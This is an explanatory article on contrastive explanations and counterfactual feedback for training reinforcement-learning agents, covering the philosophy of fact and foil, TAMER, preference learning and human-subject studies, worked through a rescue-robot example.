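# Contrastive explanations and counterfactual feedback as a training signal for agents

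## What are contrastive explanations and counterfactual feedback?

A contrastive explanation explains why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. Counterfactual feedback on an action identifies a different action or situation that would have earned a different judgement. "You should have gone round" is counterfactual feedback, and adding "because it was quicker" gives a contrastive explanation as well. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people use such comparisons to explain things to each other. More recently, machine-learning researchers have tried them as a training signal, reasoning that a program may be able to learn from fewer mistakes if it is told what it should have done and why.

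### The agent and the rescue

In this field, an agent is a program that observes its situation, chooses actions and can change how it chooses. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formal description. At each step, the agent is in a state, a description of its situation. It chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, which gives each state either one fixed action or a probability for each action. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes its policy by trial and error to increase its total reward.

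Suppose a rescue robot and a human partner have to reach a victim behind a blocked door. The robot can clear the rubble, go round by a side corridor, or wait. It clears the rubble, which takes ten minutes. Its partner knows that the side corridor takes two minutes, and says the robot should have gone that way.

A programmer could try to write a reward for this task, such as points for reaching the victim minus points for every minute that passes. But Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself. This is why researchers are interested in training agents on what people say about the agents' behaviour.

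### "Why this rather than that?"

Every event has many causes, and citing most of them wouldn't help someone who asks why it happened. Oxygen is as much a cause of a fire as the spark, but people normally cite the spark. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Making a Difference* that people who ask why something happened often want to know "why this rather than that?". What happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. Someone might explain that difference by citing the Indian government's failure to store food.

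According to Lipton, an explanation of a contrast has to cite a cause that made the difference between fact and foil. Usually this is something in the history of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. In his example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains the choice if Oxford did not also invite him. Lewis's wish to be among friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

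The same test works on the rescue. "Because we have to reach the victim" doesn't explain why going round was better than clearing the rubble, since it is a reason to do either. A better answer is that the detour takes two minutes and clearing the rubble takes ten. The answer changes with the foil. If the question is why going round was better than waiting, the need to reach the victim explains the choice, and the time it takes to clear the rubble is irrelevant.

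Lipton also thought that contrastive explanations suit anyone who wants to fix something. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete explanation would include all the laws and conditions that produce the smoke. Many of those causes also make the car run normally, so removing one might stop the engine. An explanation of why the car smokes *rather than running normally* is far more likely to show the owner what to repair. An agent that has to change its policy after a mistake also has to find what to fix.

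He acknowledged the gaps in his account. It works well when both cases actually happened, but the robot never went round, so half of its comparison is a claim about what would have happened. Fact and foil also tend to differ in several ways at once, and those differences can favor different choices. For example, the side corridor might be quicker but also more likely to collapse.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought these ideas to AI researchers, drawing on a survey of over 250 social science publications. Miller concluded that people ask for explanations relative to a foil even when they don't state it. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "Why didn't she leave it closed?", "Why didn't she open the window?" or "Why didn't she let Michael open it?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil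 is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well. Miller agrees with Lipton that a full explanation, which gives all the reasons for an action without reference to an alternative, is generally harder to produce than a contrastive one.

A listener who guesses the wrong foil will answer a different question from the one asked. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he famously replied that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, by Besch and Gerstenberg, uses this story to introduce an experiment with 200 people on how listeners infer the foil. One group read short scenarios and picked the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly with a separate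 group's judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgments of what was most similar to the actual event (0.62) or what people had expected beforehand (0.58). If a trainer names the foil, the agent doesn't have to infer it.

Philosophers disagree about whether all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think it isn't, because plain why-questions have no hidden foil and need an unbroken causal chain as an answer. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes some philosophers who think all scientific explanations are contrastive, others who think none are, and a third view that the dispute is merely linguistic. The disagreement matters little for training, because even Van Bouwel and Weber associate contrastive questions with unexpected events, and a mistake that draws a correction is usually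 unexpected.

Miller uses "counterfactual" only for the case in which a *cause* is absent, and calls the *outcome* that did not occur the "foil". In explainable AI, "counterfactual explanation" has a narrower meaning, which Saulières defines as an explanation that identifies which part of the input would have to change for the output to change. An example is "If the rubble had been twice as deep, the robot would have gone round." A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that flips the choice, while a contrastive explanation describes what separates two options. Researchers often conflate the two, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024).

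### Better and worse alternatives

Psychologists sort counterfactual thoughts by direction. An upward counterfactual describes a better outcome than what happened, such as "if you had gone round, we would have got there eight minutes sooner." A downward counterfactual describes a worse one, such as "if you had waited, we would still be outside."

De Brigard (2025), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, summarises the usual theory that upward counterfactuals, which imagine a better outcome, help people prepare for next time, while downward ones, which imagine a worse outcome, offer comfort. For example, a footballer might think that a shot further to the left would have gone in. However, some upward thoughts bring no regret and some downward ones bring no relief. After bad experiences, people tend to imagine better outcomes. Gamlin, Smallman and colleagues (2020), in *Dispositional optimism weakly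 predicts upward, rather than downward, counterfactual thinking*, asked 1,150 adults to recall bad experiences and write a "what if" thought about each. On a scale from −2 (definitely worse) to 2 (definitely better), the thoughts averaged 0.98.

Those people were thinking about their own lives, though, while a trainer judges someone else's actions. De Brigard notes that people who read about another person's decision tend to imagine changing the things that person controlled, while people looking back on their own decisions tend to imagine changing outside circumstances. If anything, the first tendency helps training, because the robot can change its own actions next time.

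A downward counterfactual is still useful to an agent because it shows that waiting is worse than clearing the rubble. But it doesn't identify a better action, which is what a robot needs after making a mistake.

### One judgement in four forms

The partner in the rescue can express the same opinion in at least four ways:

- a score of −1 for clearing the rubble;
- a preference comparison, in which the partner watches one clip of the robot clearing the rubble and another of it going round, and picks the detour;
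- a named better action: "You should have gone round";
- a named better action with a reason: "You should have gone round, because the detour takes two minutes and the rubble takes ten."

The **score** is evaluative feedback, and TAMER is a well-known method for learning from it. The agent learns to predict the score a person would give each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. After a −1, the robot lowers its prediction for clearing rubble in states like this one. It learns nothing directly about the other two actions, going round and waiting, and either might be right. With hundreds of possible actions, finding the right one could take a long time.

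From a **preference comparison**, the robot learns that going round the rubble is better than clearing it. It does not learn whether waiting would have been better than both, or whether the detour was good or just less bad. The method also requires two pieces of behaviour to show someone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds on average for each comparison. In some domains, the researchers found that people could give comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

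To turn such choices into a reward, they used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each step and adds it up over each clip. Call the totals R₁ and R₂. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the robot's current estimate gives the detour a total of 3 and the rubble a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the partner will pick the detour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict who wins from a gap in points.

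Training then adjusts the reward estimate to make people's actual choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This penalty is about 0.31 if the partner picks the detour and about 1.31 if the partner picks the rubble, and the larger penalty changes the estimate more. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the detour's probability in this example from 0.73 to about 0.71.

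The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish whether an action is good in absolute terms. The formula also simplifies how people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats it as an approximation that often works, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes it as the common way to connect preferences with rewards.

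Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, extended TAMER so that a trainer who gives a −1 can also name an action that would have earned a +1. If a robot clears some rubble when it should have gone round, the trainer can tell it so. The robot then gets two labelled examples from one mistake, even if it has never tried the detour. The trainer can also keep the action and change the state, as in "clearing would have been right if the rubble had been a single plank". Karalus and Lindner allowed only upward counterfactuals, which describe a better outcome, partly because most people find these easier to imagine than worse ones.

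The robot still lacks the reason for the correction. It might learn to always go round, which could be a mistake if tomorrow's obstacle is that single plank. The correction also doesn't show whether the detour was the best action available or just an improvement.

**The named better action with a reason.** The robot now knows that the choice depended on time. The same reason favours clearing at a door where clearing the rubble takes one minute and the detour takes five. But the partner's two minutes is an estimate of a trip that nobody made, and the partner may have overlooked the state of the corridor's ceiling. The robot also needs a way to turn a sentence into a change of policy, whereas a −1 can be used in the update almost unchanged.

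The richer forms of feedback require more from the person giving them. Anyone who sees that a rescue is going badly can give a −1, but only someone who knows about the side corridor can recommend it. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate.

### Who explains to whom

All four forms go from a person to an agent. Metz and colleagues call this direction human feedback and contrast it with the opposite one, in which an agent explains its behaviour to a person. An agent can also make the comparison itself. After the rescue, the robot might use a world model (a learned model that predicts what follows from an action) to estimate how long the detour would have taken, then revise its policy without feedback from its partner.

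van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, worked on explanations from agent to person. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster, and a user asks why it moves up and then right instead of moving right to the wall and then up. The agent's route is the fact and the user's route is the foil. The method builds a second policy that follows the user's route as well as it can, simulates both, and reports the consequences that the agent expects from its own route and not from the other. The fact can be a single action, a run of actions or the whole policy.

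The direction affects what kind of reason the listener gets. Miller distinguishes a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the decision was made. The partner's remark about two minutes and ten justifies the detour, but the partner may not know what happened in the robot's software. If the partner asks why the robot cleared the rubble rather than going round, a useful answer must accurately describe how the robot chose, or the partner will correct the wrong thing.

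If an experiment finds that people understand an agent better when it gives them contrastive explanations, that is not evidence that agents learn faster when people give explanations to them. An agent's explanation can improve its own training only indirectly, by helping the person give better feedback.

### Contrastive learning is a different thing

Contrastive learning is a technique for training a neural network, which turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. The training makes the representations of related inputs more similar and those of unrelated inputs less similar. It doesn't require one input to be better than the other, or an explanation of why they differ.

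Karalus and Lindner's method combines the two ideas. Their agent learns from the two labelled examples and also receives a penalty based on its representations of what it did and of the alternative. The penalty is the cosine of the angle between these representations, or zero if the cosine is negative, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the representations of "clear the rubble here" and "go round here" apart until they are no longer similar. The fact and the foil supply the pair, but the penalty contains no information about why one of them was better.

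## How does a contrastive explanation differ from a full one?

After the rescue, the partner could give the robot a full explanation, with every consideration behind going round:

> You should have gone round because we have to reach the victim, the side corridor leads to the right room, you fit through it, your battery would have lasted the trip, and it takes only two minutes. The ceiling there is weak, but it would probably have held.

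A contrastive explanation keeps only the points on which going round differs from clearing the rubble:

> You should have gone round because the detour takes two minutes and the rubble takes ten, although the corridor's ceiling is weaker.

The victim, the right room, the robot's width and its battery count equally for both routes, so the partner leaves them out, which cuts six considerations to two. The contrastive explanation also includes the ten minutes that the rubble takes. The full one lacks this, since it can list all the merits of the detour without it.

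### Working out the difference

Several researchers have written programs that produce contrastive explanations in which the program explains its own choice. The fact is therefore the option the program recommends, rather than a mistake.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) worked on a system that steers ships away from collisions. The system gives each possible route seven penalties, for things such as collision risk, breaches of the rules of the sea and changes of speed, and picks the route with the lowest total. A contrastive explanation can cite any penalty that is lower for the chosen route than for the alternative, but the system reports only the one with the biggest gap, to avoid overloading the officer on watch.

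A rescue robot could use the same method. Suppose going round the rubble gets 2 penalty points for time, 3 for the risk of the ceiling collapsing and 1 for battery use, for a total of 6. Clearing the rubble gets 10, 1 and 1, for a total of 12. The robot would go round, and the program would explain that this is quicker. It would leave out the risk of collapse, because that counts against the chosen route.

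Other methods also report the disadvantages. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a longer version of their explanation that adds the consequences only the user's route would have had. The program in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, subtracts one option's weighted scores from the other's and reports the differences in both directions. Including the disadvantages seems safer for a robot that is supposed to learn from the explanation, because a robot told only about time may take the corridor on a day when the ceiling is about to fall.

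Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, treats the contrast as a filter on the full explanation. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a way of building agents around explicit beliefs and goals. One such agent wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get some from the kitchen, visit a colleague called Ann who has a machine in her office, or go to a shop. It fetches its own card. If someone asks why, the full answer has six factors:

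- it wants kitchen coffee;
- it has its own card;
- a staff card is available;
- Ann is not in her office;
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee;
- it prefers using its own card to borrowing one.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card *instead of borrowing a colleague's*, only two factors remain, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own. The other four explain why it is getting coffee from the kitchen, which it would have done with a borrowed card too.

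A contrastive explanation leaves out more of the full one as the problem gets larger. Winikoff generated 1,000 random plans and compared full and contrastive explanations of their actions. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant as the full one grew.

A filter can only shorten an explanation, but other ways of expressing a contrast can make it longer. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, explain an agent's whole policy rather than a single action. Their full explanation gives the agent's action in every state. Their contrastive explanation gives the action only where it differs from a policy the listener already knows, and uses "same as" that policy for the rest. Suppose the known policy is to move up in the lower half of a maze and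 down in the upper half. If the agent always moves up, the full explanation needs one rule, "always up", while the contrastive one needs two, "the same in the lower half, up in the upper half".

### When the listener has another foil in mind

A contrastive explanation leaves out what the fact and the foil share, which is safe only if the listener already knows that they share it. The robot has never been in the side corridor, so it may not know that it would fit or that its battery would last. The partner knows both and leaves them out of the contrastive explanation as irrelevant, but a full explanation would have included them.

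A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a search-and-rescue drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The full explanation mentions the battery. The contrastive one explains that the drone flew towards the station instead of charging because it hadn't arrived yet. It leaves out the low battery because that is a reason for both actions. But the drone had just agreed to guide a rescue worker, and most people would probably wonder why it wasn't doing that. Participants in Winikoff's experiment preferred the full explanation even though the contrastive one named its foil, so naming the foil doesn't help much if few people would have thought of it.

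In another scenario, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which makes sense if the foil is tossing the pancake. Participants again preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that many of them never considered tossing. They may have wanted to know why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. The full explanation included the reason, which was that the first side was ready.

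If the questioner doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's program considers every valid one and keeps any factor that matters for at least one of them. This avoids guessing the wrong foil, but shortens the explanation less than using a single foil would.

Users may want to choose the foil themselves. Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced marine officers, and three wanted to pick the alternative route. One said that alternatives with reduced speed were unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other.

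### Predicting what an agent will do

Narayanan and colleagues tested whether people could use the two kinds of explanation to predict an agent's next move. They recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, leaving 51. Each participant saw an agent's position in a maze and a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) describing the agent's policy. In the full version, every path through the tree ended in an action. In the contrastive version, some paths ended in "same as Alice", where Alice was a fictional player whose simple rule the participants had memorised.

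Each participant answered four questions with each kind of explanation. The researchers varied the size of the trees so that the contrastive explanation was sometimes shorter than the full one, sometimes longer, and sometimes the same length. They told participants to put accuracy before speed and used response time as their main measure.

| Size of the trees | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with full | Correct with contrastive |
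|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | no clear difference | full | 86% | 80% |
| Full smaller | full | full | 83% | 72% |
| Both large | full | no clear difference | 90% | 80% |
| Contrastive smaller | no clear difference | no clear difference | 84% | 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. The researchers don't report effect sizes, but dividing their test statistics by the square root of the number of people gives a rough estimate. Full explanations had a moderate effect on speed, making people faster by about 0.6 standard deviations when both trees were large and by about 0.45 when the full tree was smaller.

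So the contrastive explanations needed to be much shorter only to match the full ones. Forgetting Alice's rule can't be the main reason, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind took extra mental effort. They also think contrastive explanations might compare more favorably when the full ones are too large to fit on a screen.

Unlike the partner's correction, these trees describe what the agent does without giving reasons for it. The experiment is good evidence that looking up a foil takes time, but much weaker evidence about explanations like "because the detour is quicker", which don't require the listener to look anything up.

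### Trust and preference

Winikoff's experimental results support contrastive explanations, though less clearly than they first appear to. Participants read six short scenarios, three about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. After removing inattentive and inconsistent participants, Winikoff analysed 104 responses.

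Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). Winikoff doesn't report standardised effect sizes.

The evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding is weaker. Participants rated how well they understood the robot, but nobody tested their understanding. Those who got contrastive explanations gave significantly higher ratings in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). If there were no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

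Winikoff also showed everyone both explanations side by side. People preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no significant preference in the other two. The groups did not differ in how they rated the quality of their explanations or the level of detail.

The group that received no explanations trusted the systems about as much as the other groups did. In two scenarios, they were more confident than the full-explanation group that the system had done the right thing. Another reading of the trust result, then, is that long explanations may have put people off, and contrastive ones may have done so less. Winikoff speculates along similar lines.

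In their early pilot survey of preferences, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the agent that crosses a grid with traps and a monster, and asked which one helped more. Some examples were contrastive, with the agent's second-best action or policy as the foil, while others listed all the consequences. Participants then said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave ample information. A contrast between two policies can also contain plenty of information, so this preference doesn't necessarily count against short contrastive explanations. The researchers also note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so participants may have found explanations of it trivial.

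The four marine officers found contrastive explanations useful for understanding the ship's system, but said the explanations added to the workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues did not compare contrastive explanations with full ones, and warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

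### Learning to decide without help

Buçinca and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 628 participants. They measured whether people made better decisions after the explanations stopped, which is closer to what a trainer wants from an agent. In each case, participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. They did five cases alone, then fourteen with an AI's suggestions (one group got no help), then five more alone.

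One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. The full explanation gives every reason for pilates: it is gentle, it improves strength and flexibility, and people usually do it indoors in groups. In the contrastive explanation, the AI first says that many people would choose resistance training. It acknowledges that this may build more muscle, then explains that pilates is better for flexibility.

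The researchers predicted the "many people" choice with a model trained on other people's unaided answers. In a second contrastive group, the foil was a random exercise from the list. In a third, participants chose first, and the AI then compared its suggestion with their choice. The table gives the scores on the last five cases, adjusted for participants' performance on the first five.

| Help during the middle fourteen cases | Score afterwards |
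|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Full explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, with the participant's own choice as the foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, with a predicted human choice as the foil | 47% |

Explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted human choice led to test scores 0.35 standard deviations higher than full explanations did (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The difference is less than half a question on a five-question test, but it came from only fourteen practice cases, and full explanations did not significantly improve scores compared with no help at all.

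The quality of the foil probably mattered. The group with random foils saw explanations in the same format but scored 6 points lower than the group with predicted foils, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The difference was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that even a random exercise was usually a fairly sensible choice, which would have narrowed the gap.

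More surprisingly, using people's own choices as the foil didn't work better than predicting them. The group whose own choices were used did not score significantly higher than the group with full explanations (a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.40). This may be because participants who agreed with the AI had no mistake to contrast with its suggestion and saw a full explanation instead, so their group saw fewer contrasts than the group with predicted foils. Their group also reported feeling less competent than the other groups with AI help.

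Contrastive explanations did not make people more critical of bad advice. The AI was wrong in about 29% of cases, and participants followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time, whether they saw full explanations or contrasts with a predicted choice (the foil). Buçinca and colleagues note that the foil in those cases was even worse than the suggestion, so the comparison made a bad suggestion look good. A trainer who compares the robot's mistake with another bad option could mislead it in the same way.

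### Missing what lies outside the contrast

A contrast directs attention to one difference, which can be a disadvantage if other things matter too. For example, someone explaining why Alex ate the cake can look for what distinguishes Alex from other people or the cake from other foods. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) studied how 340 adults discovered patterns that helped predict an outcome. The best predictions required more than one kind of pattern, and committing to a single contrast made people worse at discovering the alternative patterns. The one-page abstract gives no effect size.

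This need not conflict with the exercise experiment. Buçinca and colleagues tested people on the same kinds of consideration the explanations had covered, and the foil changed from case to case, so participants could hear about intensity, goals and preferences over fourteen cases. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo's participants committed to one type of contrast, and the researchers looked for the patterns this made them miss. In the rescue, a partner who always compares routes by time could teach the robot a good rule about time but nothing about ceilings.

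### Why the results differ

In the maze, participants given a contrastive explanation often had to go back to Alice's rule before they could answer. In the exercise task, the screen showed both options and the difference between them. Because the contrastive explanation often added a step in the maze but removed one in the exercise task, its effects probably differed between the two.

The studies also chose their foils differently. Contrastive explanations are supposed to address what the listener expected, and Buçinca and colleagues chose their foils by predicting those expectations. In the maze experiment, participants' only reason to expect the agent to behave like Alice was that the researchers had taught them Alice's rule. Some of Winikoff's foils matched the obvious question and some did not, which may be why preferences varied between scenarios.

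The effect of length is harder to separate from that of contrast. Narayanan and colleagues varied the two independently and found no advantage for contrast at equal length. In Winikoff's experiment, the contrastive explanation was always shorter, so any benefit could have come from brevity alone. Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations covered fewer considerations, but they also included a second option and what was wrong with it. The weaker result for random foils suggests that just seeing a second option doesn't account for the whole benefit.

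Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes, and an improvement in one doesn't always come with an improvement in another. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. Winikoff mentions an earlier experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but helped people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss. Higher trust or a higher self-rating is therefore poor evidence of learning.

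### What could carry over to training agents

These experiments tested people and didn't train any agents, so they can't establish that a contrastive explanation, such as "two minutes rather than ten", would help a robot learn faster than a full list of reasons would.

Some of the results depend on human limitations that a program may not have. A robot can store Alice's rule and look it up almost instantly, so the delay in the maze experiment is unlikely to matter much. Higher trust has no obvious counterpart in an agent that updates its policy after every correction. Shorter explanations may help the trainer more than the agent, because giving two considerations takes less effort than giving six.

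The problem of the wrong foil probably carries over to agents, at least those that learn from ordinary language. Besch and Gerstenberg also gave their foil-guessing task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the same foil as most people in 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5. Newer models may do better, but the trainer can state the foil in a few words, such as "rather than clearing the rubble". The trainer can also see the robot's mistake, whereas Buçinca and colleagues had to predict the mistakes people would make.

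A narrow contrast could also mislead an agent. If it receives only the differences between two routes, it has less information about everything else and may treat a reason that decided one case as a general rule. Whether this happens depends on how the agent uses explanations to change its policy. A fair test would train one copy of the robot on full explanations and another on contrastive ones, then compare their choices in new rescues without a trainer, including some where the choice depends on the ceiling rather than the time.

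## How does an agent learn from being told what it should have done instead?

A correction improves a robot's behaviour only if the robot has a rule for turning the correction into a change of policy. TAMER provides such a rule for plain scores, and Karalus and Lindner extended it so that the trainer can also name a better action. More recent methods use corrections to train robots that choose from a continuous range of movements, such as steering angles.

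### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent predicts the score the person would give action *a* in state *s*, written H(s, a), and takes the action with the highest predicted score.

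When the person gives a score *h*, the agent moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + step size × (h − old H(s, a))

This is the simplest version, which stores a separate number for each action in each state. Knox and Stone's agents instead calculated H from features of the situation, so a score in one state also changed the predictions for similar states. If the person gives no score, the agent changes nothing, because the person may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

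A TAMER agent considers only the next score, not its total reward, on the assumption that the person has already considered the consequences. If the partner gives −1 for clearing the rubble, that score already reflects the ten minutes.

The timing of feedback is harder to handle. An agent may act several times a second, so a key press could refer to any of its last few actions. Knox and Stone divide the credit among recent actions according to how likely it is that the person meant each one. For their faster task, they assume that people respond 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after an action. Counterfactual feedback has the same problem, since a robot that hears "you should have gone round" has to know which moment its partner means.

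Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The published methods in the main comparison learned without a person, and none cleared more than about five lines by then. But after thousands of games, the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Another nineteen people trained agents to drive a car out of a valley. For the first five attempts, these agents did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for twenty attempts, and after that the two were about equal. Human scores were therefore most useful at the beginning, when an agent learning alone has little experience to learn from.

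### Adding a better action

Each piece of feedback in TAMER is a triple of a state, an action and a score. In Karalus and Lindner's version, the trainer can add a second triple with either a different action (a counterfactual action) or a different state (a counterfactual state).

Suppose the rescue robot's predictions at the blocked door are 0.20 for clearing the rubble, 0.10 for going round and 0.15 for waiting, and the step size is 0.5. The robot clears the rubble and its partner gives −1, so the prediction for clearing becomes 0.20 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.20) = −0.40. If the partner also gives +1 to going round, this extra triple raises the prediction for going round to 0.10 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.55.

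| Feedback | Clear | Go round | Wait | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Clear |
| −1 for clearing | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Wait |
| −1 for clearing, +1 for going round | −0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | Go round |

Given only the score, the robot makes a second mistake by waiting. Another −1 lowers the prediction for waiting to −0.425, and the robot goes round on its third attempt. Knox and Stone rely on this process for exploration, since a good trainer keeps penalising bad actions until the agent tries something else. This can be slow if many bad actions start with higher predictions than the right one.

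A single +1 for going round isn't always enough to make the robot choose it. If clearing had started at 0.80 and waiting at 0.70, the robot would have cleared the rubble first and then waited, because the prediction for going round only reached 0.55. The robot can also recover from bad advice. If the corridor's ceiling is falling in and the partner gives −1 for the detour, the prediction for going round drops from 0.55 to −0.225, and the robot waits next time.

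The partner can also describe a counterfactual state, for example by saying that clearing would have been right for a single plank. The robot then raises its prediction for clearing planks, which is useful at some later door. At this door, the three predictions are the same as after a plain −1, so the robot still waits. A counterfactual state shows the agent the limits of a rule but, unlike a counterfactual action, doesn't give it an alternative action.

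### The three-part loss

Karalus and Lindner's agent uses a neural network to calculate H. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. In outline, the loss has three parts:

loss = error on what the agent did + error on the counterfactual + max(0, cos θ)

The first two parts train the network on the two scores. The third penalizes similar representations until the angle θ between them reaches 90°.

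Otherwise, lowering the network's prediction for one example could also lower it for the other, because "clear the rubble here" and "go round here" share the same door, rubble and victim. If the network's last layer just multiplies each number in a representation by a weight and adds up the results, two representations that point the same way always get predictions with the same sign. The network then can't give −1 to clearing and +1 to going round, but it can if the two representations are at right angles.

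The penalty also has a possible drawback. When two actions are similar in many respects and differ in only one that matters, such as time, pushing their representations apart could make it harder for the agent to apply what it knows about one to the other.

### Why a better action should speed up learning

Karalus and Lindner support their method with a standard theorem called the performance difference lemma, which compares an agent's old policy with a new one. It uses a quantity called the advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better the agent would do by taking that action once and then returning to its old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The lemma states that

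performance of new policy − performance of old policy = expected total of the advantages of the new policy's actions

where the total covers every step the agent takes under the new policy.

In the rescue, the robot's old policy is to clear the rubble, which takes ten minutes. The detour takes two, so going round has an advantage of eight minutes. If the robot changes nothing else, it gets eight minutes faster when it meets such a door once in every rescue, and four minutes faster on average when it meets one in every second rescue.

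A plain −1 doesn't guarantee that the robot will improve. The robot could respond by waiting five minutes and then clearing the rubble anyway. Waiting has an advantage of minus five minutes, so the robot would be slower even though the −1 was correct. An upward counterfactual avoids this by naming an action with a positive advantage.

The argument depends on the trainer being right, since the lemma is about true advantages and the trainer only has an estimate of them. It also assumes that the correction doesn't make other choices worse. A neural network shares its weights across states, so a robot that learns to go round at one door may start going round at others where it shouldn't. The lemma is a good reason to expect faster learning, but we can't use it to predict how much faster.

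### What the experiments found

Karalus and Lindner tested the method in three simulated environments. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart; in LunarLander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft; and in MiniGrid, it finds its way around a small grid. A program acted as the trainer. The researchers repeated the training with 25 random seeds so that a few lucky runs wouldn't decide the result. They also made the feedback less frequent and less accurate, as a person's might be.

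A counterfactual gives the agent an extra labelled example, which might help regardless of its content. To separate this effect from the effect of naming something better, Karalus and Lindner included controls that used random samples and downward counterfactuals, which name something worse.

Agents learned faster with the counterfactual feedback. Counterfactual actions helped more reliably than counterfactual states, and the gain was largest early in training. Both results fit the rescue example. A counterfactual action changes the robot's next choice at the same door, while a counterfactual state may only matter later. The gain shrinks once the robot already prefers the detour, because its partner has nothing left to correct.

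The benefit should also depend on the number of actions. CartPole has only two, pushing left and pushing right. If pushing left was a mistake, the trainer adds little by naming the alternative, because a program could infer it. Naming the better action helps much more when there are dozens to choose from.

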